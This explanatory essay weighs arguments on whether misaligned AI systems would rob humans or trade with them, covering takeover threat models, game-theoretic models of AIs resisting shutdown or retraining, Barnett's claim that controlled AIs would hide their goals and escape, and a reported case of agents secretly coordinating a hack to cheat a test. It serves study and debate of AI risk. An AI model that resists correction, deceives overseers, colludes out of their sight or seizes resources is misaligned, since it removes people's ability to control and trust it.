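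### The standard worry

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. The usual argument that such a system would be dangerous starts from the fact that an AI can cure more diseases, prove more theorems or clean more factories if it has more energy, computers and money, and can do none of these things if someone turns it off. AI safety researchers infer that systems with very different final goals will tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and protecting themselves. They call this the *instrumental convergence thesis*.

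The best-known illustration comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. It competes with people for materials but has no grudge against them. People cannot stop it if it is a *superintelligence*, an AI far more able than the best humans.

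The thesis supports the claim that the strong have some reason to take from the weak. The claim that they always take also requires the premise that nothing outweighs this reason.

### Punishment, rivals, patience and credit

Thompson argues that an AI could be misaligned and overwhelmingly strong without causing a catastrophe. He assumes an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something humans produce, such as zinc to make paperclips. He then weakens the humans' position step by step.

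A government can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or cutting its electricity. It will do so only if humans would lose less by punishing the AI than by putting up with the theft. If they would lose 10 from a theft and 4 from punishing it, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If they would lose 15 from punishing it, the AI steals. Thompson accepts that humans might tolerate some theft, just as societies tolerate some crime. But an AI could take advantage of this by stealing 3 at a time, less than the 4 humans would lose by punishing it, much as states have seized small pieces of territory that were not worth a war. To prevent this, humans would need to be willing to punish thefts even when each one was too small to justify it.

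In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control other areas. Because humans can move some of their production to a rival's area, the local AI takes less from them so that they will stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It depends on people being able to move their production, and mines and farmland can't be moved. He also concedes that the AIs might collude.

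Thompson then considers a single AI that rules everyone and has no rivals. If it is patient, it has the same reason as Olson's stationary bandit to tax people lightly enough that they keep producing. He expects it to be very patient, because a digital system can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

An AI that could live for ever might still lack this patience. Suppose it values every future year equally but can invest whatever it seizes at a 50% annual return. A unit it receives next year is then worth two-thirds of a unit it receives now, so it acts as if its discount factor were 0.67. That is below the 0.74 that the ruler in the earlier example needed to prefer taxing, so this AI would loot. An AI that expected another system to replace it soon might do the same.

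Thompson also criticises proposals to give AIs only short-term goals, which some researchers think would make them less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. He argues that this could backfire because a short-sighted AI has the least reason to keep humans productive. His warning applies to a short-sighted AI that is already strong enough to rob everyone. The proposals are meant to make an AI less likely to try to become that strong, so any assessment of them has to weigh that benefit against the risk he describes.

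In his bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take from humans and no stake in their future. He borrows Leeson's idea of trade on credit and suggests that humans could choose to produce only enough to live on until the AI paid them for future output. But this wouldn't protect the cities, mines and power stations that humanity has already built, which can't be hidden.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans cannot credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is short-sighted. Even if people avoid that outcome, they may still be very badly off. In his model, an AI that is too strong to punish and deals with humans repeatedly never trades with them, but only takes less than it could. He accepts that it might enslave them, and argues that it would then provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that these increased their output.

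The argument also needs a fourth condition, that human output stays valuable to the AI. If the AI can get more zinc by running the mines with its own machines, patience gives it no reason to spare the miners, as in the earlier case of a ruler with settlers of his own. Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans and harms them only as a side effect, for instance through pollution, and suggests that humans could pay it to do less damage. But such an AI would have little use for payment unless humans owned something it wanted, which it could take instead.

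### Why a better producer may still hire a worse one

Thompson appeals to *comparative advantage* to defend the premise that human output will stay valuable. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by spending time on that task, even if it does the task badly.

Suppose an AI system and a human can each spend an hour on research or on repairing machines.

| | Research in an hour | Repairs in an hour | Research given up for each repair |
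|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1,000 units | 10 | 100 units |
| Human | 1 unit | 1 | 1 unit |

The AI is better than the human at both research and repairs, but it gives up 100 units of research for each repair it makes, while the human gives up only 1. If the AI gives the human 40 units of research for a repair, it is 60 units better off than if it had done the repair itself, and the human is 39 units better off. Both would benefit from trading a repair for any amount between 1 and 100 units. If the AI became ten times better at research and no better at repairs, it would be willing to trade as many as 1,000 units for a repair.

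Salib and Goldstein (2026) use this reasoning in *AI Rights for Human Safety* to argue that humans and AIs could keep trading long after AIs surpass humans at every task. But they note that an AI is unlikely to be short of time, since it can copy itself. Its copies would still need computer chips and electricity, so the argument depends on which of these is scarce.

An AI that is short of chips may want to hire people, who don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, so an AI that is short of energy would be competing with them for it. Suppose a robot uses 1 unit of energy to make a repair, while a human uses 5 units, in the form of food, heat and light. Hiring the human would then waste energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

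Comparative advantage also protects people only while some tasks use up something the AI values more than human work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human advantages are increasingly limited to two shrinking areas: work that draws on physical experience, and work whose results are hard to measure. It suggests that people may still be useful for checking what AIs produce and deciding what AIs should aim at, but describes these roles as precarious because AIs are getting better at measuring and simulating the world. This is consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, which allows for trade even when one party is worse at everything, but it suggests that the gains from trading with humans may become very small.

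### A wage too low to live on

Even when trade benefits both sides, it may not pay the weaker one enough to live. Suppose a day of human work saves an AI one hour of computing, and cheaper chips lower the cost of that hour to $5. The AI won't pay more than $5 for the day's work. If food and shelter cost $10 a day, a person with no other income would starve, even though he would be worse off without the job.

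The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull loads, but tractors and lorries had made that work worth less than the feed, stabling and land it required. If AIs made human labour worthless in a similar way, some people could still live on income from land and shares, which horses cannot own, but only as long as AIs respected their property.

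### When the land is worth more than the work

The theory of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the possibility that one party could take what the other has. Suppose a community lives on land that could supply an AI with 100 units of energy a day. The people's work saves the AI 20 units a day, and it gives them 10 in return, so it gains 10 from trade. If the AI seized the land and did the work itself, it would gain 100. It would therefore prefer to trade only if its losses from taking and holding the land were equivalent to more than 90 units a day.

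Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with current methods would wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun Is Big, but Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight* points out that comparative advantage did not guarantee that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. Likewise, it does not imply that humans can use the sunlight falling on Earth to make anything a superintelligence would value more than what the superintelligence could make with that sunlight.

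Yudkowsky argues that people have no reason to give something away just because it is a small part of their wealth. He is answering the common argument that an AI with access to the solar system would lose very little by sparing the Earth, which intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth about $170 billion, is $77, and Yudkowsky says Arnault would not send a stranger $77 just because the stranger asked.

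But many rich people give money to strangers because they care about them at least a little. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an AI might spare humans if it cared about them even very slightly, since sparing them would take so little of its resources. Soares doubts that an AI's concern for humans would take a form humans would welcome. An AI that liked having people around might prefer to design new ones that suited it better. An AI might also have to give up more to spare humanity at first, because it would start out on Earth and need nearby materials to leave.

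Yudkowsky and Soares also think that an AI would have reason to act against humans for its own safety. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. This resembles the fear that leads a strong state to attack a rising neighbour, and it could make the AI hostile even if it didn't want people's land. The fear explains less well why the AI would have to kill everyone. An AI that controlled the factories that make advanced chips could stop humans from building a rival with much less effort. People would lose a great deal of freedom but might keep their homes and farms.

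Together, these objections show that an AI strong enough to take everything has no reason based on comparative advantage to leave humans with resources it can use better. None of them shows that it would take everything.

### Whether humans would be like ants

People who expect a superintelligence to disregard us sometimes say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, disputed the comparison in *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023). She argued that ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning places we can't reach, mending small cracks, and keeping other insects off crops. She guessed that a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 worth of food a day. We can't get most of these services by force. In her view, we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or agree on a price.

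The main obstacle to trade between humans and ants is that they can't communicate. Humans and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle even if an AI were as far above us in ability as we are above ants. A large gap in ability therefore does not prove that trade is impossible.

It does not show how much the weaker party would get. Suppose a family could talk to the ants in its kitchen, and an exterminator charged $200. The ants could offer to leave for less than that, and both sides would be better off than if the family called the exterminator. But the ants would still lose the kitchen, and if poison cost only $2, they would get less than $2 for leaving. Language lets the weak bargain over what fighting would waste, as in Fearon's models, but it doesn't give them a claim to anything more. The Melians and the Cherokee, for example, were dispossessed by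 people they could talk to.

We would also have less reason to employ ants if we learned to build robots as small as they are. An AI that could design machines for any job might likewise stop needing people, however well it understood them.

### Why each side might strike first

Some misaligned AIs would be unable to overpower humanity. The legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein focus on AIs of roughly human ability, which could do great harm but would run a serious risk in an all-out conflict. They argue that current law pushes humans and these AIs towards such a conflict.

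An AI system is legally the property of the company that made it. The company wants the system to serve only the company's goals, so it has a reason to shut down or retrain one that pursues other goals, even harmless ones. A system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80%. The AI can't achieve its goals if it is shut down or given new ones, so it has a reason to resist. Police and governments would take the owner's side, which gives the AI a reason to disable them too. Both sides have a reason to make any attack decisive, because an opponent that survived could strike back.

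Salib and Goldstein model relations between humans and AI as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. Humans can attack simply by switching the AI off.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans leave the AIs alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for the AIs in either case, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had kept the peace. Economists call this kind of game a *prisoner's dilemma*.

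The result depends on assuming that a surprise attack is very profitable. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 2,500, each side would do better to keep the peace as long as it expected the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The model also treats humanity as a single player. In reality, a company gains most of the benefit of shutting down a disobedient AI, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will retaliate. A company may therefore attack when humanity would be wiser not to.

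Threatening AIs with legal penalties would not deter them much, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing left to lose. The two sides also could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because an attack might leave no court to hear the case and no victim to bring it.

### The right not to be shut down

A more obvious remedy is to protect AIs from the worst treatment, for instance by forbidding companies to delete them or change their goals. Companies could still make them work full time. Suppose this protection gives AIs 1,500 if they obey and leaves humans with 3,500. The war wouldn't happen, because AIs would rather obey than get 1,000 by attacking, and humans would rather exploit them than get 3,000 by leaving them alone.

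But the peace is fragile. If the winner of a surprise attack would get 3,999 instead of 5,000, no level of protection would work. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience attractive to the AIs, and would end up with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. Humans would also be less safe if they became kinder and let the AIs pursue their own goals, because the AIs could then gain 5,000 by attacking.

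Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AIs would believe the promise, because humans would have to give up whatever it grants to AIs. The more humans promised, the more they would gain by breaking the promise.

### Contracts and property

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights, and shareholders and customers deal with them without assuming that corporations share their values. An AI could, for example, invent a vaccine in return for some computing power to use as it liked. A court could enforce a deal that small, though it could never enforce a peace treaty between humans and AIs.

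Suppose a surprise attack would win 5,000, while each deal is worth 3 to each side. An attack ends the relationship, but the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 deals, each has gained 5,001, more than an attack would have won. Salib and Goldstein conclude that trade makes it credible that both sides will keep the peace, because each has more to lose by breaking it.

They leave discounting out of this calculation and suggest that including it would only increase the number of deals needed. But discounting can also mean that no number of deals is enough. If each deal counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 300 today. For the total to reach 5,000, each deal must count for at least 99.94% as much as the previous one, which could be realistic if the two sides made thousands of deals a day. If each year's gains count for 95% of the previous year's, trade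 must be worth at least 250 a year to each side to reach the same total. The argument therefore works only if trade is both long-lasting and valuable compared with what an attacker could seize.

Even with trade, mutual fear could lead to war, because if one side is going to attack, the other does better to attack too. When trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better to keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. When trade is worth 5,001, it has to be more than 99.9% sure. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by giving both sides a visible reason to expect cooperation, as possession does in property disputes.

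There is evidence that trade has reduced violence among humans. Indian towns with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Because the people in these studies could not have gained much by wiping out their trading partners, the findings are weaker evidence about a party that could.

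Property also lets courts deter an AI with fines and other penalties, because an AI with wealth and plans of its own has something to lose. In Hume's terms, rights let humans make an AI feel their resentment, but only while humans control the courts.

### Which rights would make AIs more dangerous

If trade made AIs much stronger, they might eventually gain more by attacking than by trading. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. Rapid improvement could shift the balance of power and tempt humans to attack first. Copies could soon outnumber people and coordinate against them. Privacy would make it harder for humans to judge how strong the AIs were, and Fearon identifies such uncertainty as one cause of war.

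These limits may be hard to combine with secure property rights for AIs. An AI that can spend its earnings on any computers it likes could run more copies of itself, so someone would have to inspect how it used the computers.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs an inalienable right to own their *weights*, the numbers that encode what a trained system has learned, and the computing power they need to exist. This would make AIs more secure but remove one of the main penalties that humans could threaten. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that a stable legal status could give advanced AIs a reason to cooperate, and notes that humans can take an AI offline for a while without permanently harming it. If so, humans might be able to give AIs rights and keep the ability to shut them down. But a temporary shutdown would reassure an AI only if it believed that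 someone would turn it back on.

### When AIs no longer want human labour

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal fails if humans have nothing left to offer. AIs might still buy land or materials from people for a time, but once they had bought what they wanted, they would again do best to seize the rest. A footnote suggests prolonging the peace with a system that would automatically destroy resources the AIs valued if they took over. The system would make conquest less profitable, but an accident could set it off, and a sufficiently capable AI might disable it before taking over.

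If humans and AI systems expect human labour to lose its value, they could come into conflict long before it does. Suppose trade is worth 300 a year to each side and both know exactly when it will end. Once fewer than 17 years remain, the rest of the trade is worth less than the 5,000 a side could win by a surprise attack. Each side then has a reason to attack first. Both can foresee this, so each has a reason to attack even earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date, so peace may never begin. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation in their model requires a game with no fixed end. In practice nobody would know the end date, so this unravelling is less likely, but a growing chance that trade will soon end still makes peace worth less.

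Salib and Goldstein say that superintelligent AIs able to reliably overpower humanity may need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. AI rights could make the period before such AIs exist safer, but would protect people afterwards only if the AIs still gained from trading with them.

### Barnett's case for AI freedom

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett (2024) supports the same kind of rights with an argument about deception. He expects misaligned AIs to appear before any AI can take over the world. Because their owners will be able to change or delete them at any time, he argues, these AIs will have a strong reason to hide their real goals and try to escape. If humans respond only with tighter controls, he predicts that mistrust between humans and AIs will escalate.

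An AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible risks being caught and switched off if it steals, and then it would make no paperclips. If the law lets it earn money, it can buy paperclips openly. Barnett argues that most AIs with unusual goals would be in a similar position, except any that valued stealing for its own sake. He would keep some controls, and he thinks humans would lose little by granting AIs rights if AIs turned out to share human goals, since they could give their earnings away.

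A critic in the comments compared this to giving burglars our money so that they don't have to sneak around at night. Whatever the law forbids, an AI that would gain by doing it has a reason to look for ways to do it in secret. If AIs aren't allowed to own property, some will try to get it anyway. If they are allowed to own property but not to release dangerous viruses, some will consider releasing them, because AIs don't get sick.

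The comparison with burglary overlooks that the proposal would let AIs work for money, and a burglar with a good job has more to lose. But while owning property makes it possible to punish an AI, the threat deters it only if it is likely enough to be caught, as the critic's example of a virus shows. Suppose an AI could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. On average it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth, so it would go ahead. If the chance of being caught were above 50%, it would not.

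Barnett replied that people with different values usually live together peacefully, and cited Fearon's argument that both sides in a conflict can normally find a bargain better than fighting. The critic gave two reasons to doubt that this would carry over to AIs. Most humans strongly want to fit in with those around them, and an AI may have no such desire. The bargain could also amount to extortion. People would rather pay an AI than suffer a pandemic, but once they had paid, the same AI or another one could demand more.

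## Whether AI systems would keep humans inside a shared property system

Olson's stationary bandit spares his subjects because he lives on what they produce, and Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to keep the peace for as long as they gain from trading with humans. Neither reason applies to people who have nothing useful to offer. On a different argument, even these people would be safe, because AI systems will need secure property in their dealings with one another and could not rob humans without putting that security at risk.

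### Choosing a country to retire in

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares choosing what kind of robots to have in the future with choosing a country to move to. He argues that someone who had to emigrate would look for a place that wanted their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept robbery in check. They wouldn't look for a country full of sickly people, or choose one by how its citizens answer surveys about their values. Hanson thinks people make similar mistakes about robots. Most of his students wanted weak, stupid ones that would stay beneath them, while experts at a workshop would accept very capable robots but thought it essential that these have the right values.

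While robots are not much more capable than people, Hanson wants them to be productive partners who obey the law. Once they are vastly more capable, living among them would be like retiring abroad. A pensioner has no skills to sell, so he mainly needs the locals to respect his savings. If robots use the same law to keep the peace with humans as they use among themselves, Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on a small part of an enormous economy.

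He doesn't explain why robots would keep applying the same law to humans as to themselves. A country that robs its foreign pensioners will get no new ones, and the pensioners' home governments may retaliate. Humans who retired among far stronger AIs would have no home government to retaliate for them.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies to Hanson that people would in principle do far better with an AI that wanted them to be happy than with one that merely traded with them. Hanson could accept this and still put law first, because it is hard to check what an AI values, and people will need some other protection if its makers get its values wrong.

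### The fear of being next

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* offers a reason why powerful AIs might keep to a law that also protects the weak. It treats law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever someone tries to dominate another. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must first persuade most of the powerful to abandon this commitment, and any of them may report the plot. If the plotters have to approach 50 others, and each has a 5% chance of reporting them, the plot has about an 8% chance of staying secret.

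Even a successful plot would leave the robbers less well protected. They would belong to a smaller group that had just shown how to rob a minority, and many of them could be in the next minority to be robbed.

guive, whose full name is Guive Assadi, bases his case for AI property rights on the same fear. He works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. His main example is Alaska, where property that the federal government doesn't own is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks other Americans hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards.

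Other Americans would plausibly lose money by seizing Alaska and sharing it among themselves. Each would make a one-time gain of about $3,000. American households own well over $100 trillion, so if the seizure lowered the value of their own property by even 1%, they would lose more than they gained.

But the United States has dispossessed a minority without making the majority fear for their own property. In 1942 the government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, into camps. Many lost their farms and businesses or had to sell them for very little.

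Assadi also cites War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks seized Russia's factories and grain between 1918 and 1921. He told Filan in the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia's civil war accounts for some of the collapse. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took from people who were producing. Robbing humans who no longer produced anything would not directly reduce output, so most of the AIs' losses would have to come from fear of further seizures.

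The less humans own, the less fear of later losses it would take to deter AIs from robbing them. Suppose humans own a fraction h of everything, AIs own the rest, and the AIs would divide what they took in proportion to what each already has. The robbery would multiply each AI's wealth by 1/(1 − h). If it also added p to the chance that an AI would later lose everything, that AI's expected wealth would be (1 − p)/(1 − h) times its present wealth. It would lose on average whenever p was greater than h.

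| Share of all property that humans own (h) | Increase in each AI's wealth from taking it | Added risk of losing everything that would deter the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | More than 5% |
| 20% | 25% | More than 20% |
| 50% | 100% | More than 50% |
| 80% | 400% | More than 80% |

Fear therefore protects humans less when they own more, and least if AIs become strong enough to take everything while humans still own most of the world. Assadi expects AIs to earn and invest until they own most property. That would reduce the temptation to take what humans own, but only if AIs' wealth keeps pace with their power.

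### Whether idle owners are a special case

Filan doubts that AIs would see themselves in the humans' position, because they could agree to rob only those who produce nothing. Every AI that still did useful work would then expect to be safe.

Assadi answers that AIs become obsolete too. He imagines three kinds of AI of increasing ability. The weakest do useful work today but will one day live on their savings, as humans do. A rule that lets others rob the useless is bad for anyone who expects to become useless. Assadi anticipates the objection that upgrades could keep old AIs useful forever, and asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan replies that designers can make an AI easy to upgrade, whereas nobody designed the brain.

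English history offers a rough test of whether seizing one group's property endangers other owners. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed the monasteries, which by a common estimate held around a quarter of the country's landed wealth, and the Crown sold much of their land to private buyers, who evidently did not expect to lose their own property next. In 1547 his son's government seized the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead. So the precedent did endanger others, but mainly institutions that resembled the monasteries. An ageing AI would resemble humans because it was idle and newer AIs because it was an AI, so its safety would depend on which resemblance the newer AIs acted on.

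The argument also depends on continued progress. The last and best generation of AIs would have no successors to fear. If earlier generations expected the last one to rob them however they behaved, they would gain nothing by setting it a good example. Assadi thinks changing tastes and institutions would keep making old AIs obsolete even after scientific progress ended.

He adds that the best AIs might fear a strike. Suppose they do 60% of all work, weaker AIs do the other 40%, and humans do none. If the best AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might refuse to work for the same wages, or at all. Filan objects that the best AIs could then seize the strikers' computers and run copies of themselves on them, an option human conquerors don't have with captured land. Assadi replies that computers are easy to destroy, so weaker AIs could threaten to wreck their own. He also thinks there will always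 be demand for small, cheap models to do simple jobs, so anyone who wiped them out would have to build more.

A more basic doubt is whether sparing the weak would persuade anyone stronger to spare you. Filan points out that people who expect AIs to surpass humans could set a good example by sparing pigs, yet most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi answers that pigs are not party to any mutual rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about more capable AIs, whereas AIs will know that successors are coming. Both differences are real, but the people Filan mentions have thought about becoming the weaker party, and most of them eat meat anyway.

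### One AI or many

Assadi names three focal points that AIs might adopt instead of the present property system: recognising property only for a single superintelligence, only for those that coordinate far better than humans, or only for AIs.

He argues that a single dominant AI is unlikely, but concedes that one would have no reason to respect anyone's property. If it robbed someone, there would be no other powerful agents to learn a lesson from the robbery, so it would be in the position of Hobbes's man of irresistible power.

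The usual route to one is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whether this happens depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If r is 2, each doubling of total research takes half as long as the one before, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so progress slows down.

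Assadi thinks it is about as likely as not that r has exceeded 1 in recent AI research, although the estimates are very noisy. He still puts the chance of an explosion at only 5–10%. Recent progress has relied on more chips and more data from people, and in an explosion the AIs would have to manage without new supplies of either.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to arguments of this kind in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think an early breakthrough could let one AI dominate its rivals, though they call whether this would happen a hard question. Several AIs might also merge, or build a joint successor to pursue a mixture of their goals. They count any number of copies working towards the same goal as one AI. A million copies of a system whose only goal was paperclips would pose no threat to one another, so an economy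 with many AIs might contain only a few independent parties.

The number of independent parties matters even if no single one dominates, because three AIs that together held more than half of all power could plot against everyone else far more easily than three million AIs with the same combined share.

### Why the speed of change matters

If there is no explosion, Assadi expects AIs to gain power gradually, because their skills are so uneven. At the start of 2026, he wrote, the best models beat almost all professional programmers at contest problems but could not fully replace junior ones. That comparison will go out of date quickly, but his argument requires only that AIs overtake humans at different tasks at different times. In the meantime, they would work alongside people and have reason to use human contracts, companies and courts. By the time human labour was obsolete, the AIs' own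 wealth would depend on a system that also recognised human owners.

That could happen only if the law let AIs own something. Assadi would give property rights to AIs whose goals stay consistent over time, though he thinks the models available when he spoke to Filan did not yet meet that condition. Filan wonders who would pay to train an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi answers that companies would train AIs that wanted to hand over their earnings, which would give the companies a commercial reason to get an AI's goals right. He argues that the danger of a revolt is not a strong enough reason, because a company that mistreats its AIs makes all the profit while everyone shares the risk.

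Filan objects that if companies could make AIs hand over their wages willingly, they could make them safe in other ways too, and there would be little need for property rights. Assadi replies that goals may drift as AIs build and copy later AIs, and he wants the property system in place before that happens. As a compromise, he suggests the law could give a company a share of its AI's income.

A slow transition gives humans longer to notice a problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the final property system will include them. Assadi infers from colonial history that a gradual mixing of humans and AIs would be safer than a sudden encounter with a separate, much stronger AI society. But the Cherokee lost their homeland after decades of dealing with their neighbours under treaties.

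### AIs that can trust each other

Property rules are useful to people partly because people can't read one another's minds. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would have the same need for them. Two AIs might inspect each other's workings to check for dishonesty, redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted to enforce their bargains. Humans couldn't join in, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

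Assadi thinks this underestimates how hard coordination is. As Fearon pointed out, rational parties can fail to reach a bargain because they have private information or can't commit themselves to its terms. Greater intelligence doesn't remove either problem. Neural networks are opaque even to the AIs that run on them, so exchanging copies may reveal little. One side could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer, and a less capable AI might be unable to find it.

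To be a danger, though, AIs would only need to coordinate well enough to rob humans without going on to rob each other. Colonial powers managed this despite a good deal of mistrust among themselves.

Assadi compares humans among AIs to a man who sells ice cream on a beach in a world with Amazon. The seller could not understand how Amazon runs its warehouses, yet Amazon leaves his cart alone. Filan accepts that people may be able to take part in simpler kinds of trade without understanding more elaborate ones, but he expects AIs to discover some forms of cooperation that humans can't take part in. One possible example is accurately simulating a potential partner to see whether he would cheat.

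The comparison is also weak because Amazon and the ice cream seller are both subject to a state that would punish Amazon for taking the cart. The seller's safety shows that a common arbiter can protect a weak trader, but it is poor evidence of how Amazon would treat him without one. Assadi's case therefore depends on AIs collectively acting as an arbiter that protects humans.

AI systems might not reliably keep humans inside a shared property system. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of trying to seize humans' property, and that the first success makes others more likely to follow. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is 63%. Assadi answers that AIs might police one another to protect the system, as he thinks the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

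Some evidence suggests that AI agents can organise themselves without permission. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of the company Hugging Face over several days, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to a summary by Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used the board, although they were running in separate sandboxes. But they all belonged to one company and were trying to cheat on the same test, and the LessWrong version of the report mentions one agent that refused to take part. None of them had property to lose, so the incident is weak evidence of whether AIs with different goals would trust one another enough to divide up what humans own.

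### The line between AIs and humans

Under Assadi's third focal point, property for AIs only, AIs could rob humans and still respect each other's property. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute his premise that the robbery would make AIs afraid of each other. Nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking his hens' eggs, and in their view AIs could likewise consistently break faith with humans while keeping faith with one another. This is Hume's limiting case again, and slave-owning societies showed that such a division can last for generations.

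*Might law save us from uncaring AI* accepts that a clear line between humans and AIs would weaken both protections it describes. AIs plotting to rob humans would know whom to approach and could expect sympathy. AIs would also be less afraid of the precedent, since robbing humans would look like a special case with an obvious stopping point. The post therefore recommends a wide variety of robots, mixtures of human and machine, and plenty of trade and friendship between them, so that the line is harder to draw.

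Assadi replies that most natural dividing lines never lead to war, and that future conflicts may set one group of humans and AIs against another. Alliances do cut across such lines, but they may protect the weaker partner only while the stronger one needs help. The Tlaxcalans helped the Spanish defeat the Aztecs and then ended up under Spanish rule.

The law's treatment of AIs could itself sharpen the division between them and humans. Assadi warns that AIs without rights would have a shared grievance against all humans, and notes that slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres, such as the killing of the French in Haiti in 1804. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* says it would be terrible to apply different laws to humans and AIs from the start. Yet Salib and Goldstein want to deny AIs privacy and the freedom to copy themselves, limits nobody proposes for people. These restrictions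 could slow the growth of AI power, but they would also remind every AI that it belongs to a separate group from humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AIs would let humans keep their property just because existing law does. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They argue that nobody can predict when the humans there will revolt, but that it is safe to predict they will end up in charge. One objection is that many owners keep property they could never defend or manage. A baby can inherit an estate, for example, and a court will appoint someone to manage it. But the people who run the courts were once babies themselves and usually care about children, whereas AIs would have no such tie to humans unless their makers had managed to create one.

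Assadi told Filan that he would put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% even if governments followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. These figures are guesses. He worries most about a single AI that rapidly outgrows everyone else.

He also expects wars and revolutions to continue, with some people losing their property. He thinks Jefferson's plan to pressure Indians into selling most of their land made economic sense for the United States, though he doesn't call it just. So even if his argument succeeds, it counts mainly against AIs taking everything, and they could still take a great deal.

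### Losing property lawfully

A group can lose most of what it has without anyone breaking the rules of property. Between about 1760 and 1830, the British Parliament passed thousands of acts that divided England's open fields and commons into private plots. People with legal title received land. Many cottagers whose only claim was the custom of grazing a cow on the common received little or nothing, and they could not vote in elections for Parliament, whose members were mostly landowners. Historians still dispute how much their descendants gained from more productive farms.

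Taxes could have a similar effect. Suppose a retired couple own a plot of land worth $300,000 and pay a 1% land tax of $3,000 a year out of an income of $30,000. If data centre companies bid the plot up to $5 million, the tax rises to $50,000 and the couple have to sell. The sale leaves them rich if they can move to cheaper land. But if data centres and solar farms have bid up land everywhere, $5 million will only buy them another plot with the same tax bill.

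AIs that could vote, or buy enough influence over those who did, might set such taxes on purpose. Fear of being next should restrain them somewhat, since a tax on idle owners might one day fall on obsolete AIs. But a tax is easier to target at one group than a seizure is; AIs would not have to pay a tax on food, for example.

People who live on savings also need them to grow as fast as the prices of necessities. If savings earn 5% a year while the cost of food, land and energy rises by 8%, the savings will buy half as much after about 25 years. Someone who owned shares in the whole economy would be better protected, because the shares would gain from the same growth that pushed up prices. The comfortable retirement Hanson describes is therefore most plausible for people who already have capital. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of humanity owned about 2%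 of the world's wealth. People with so little would depend on governments to share the gains from growth.
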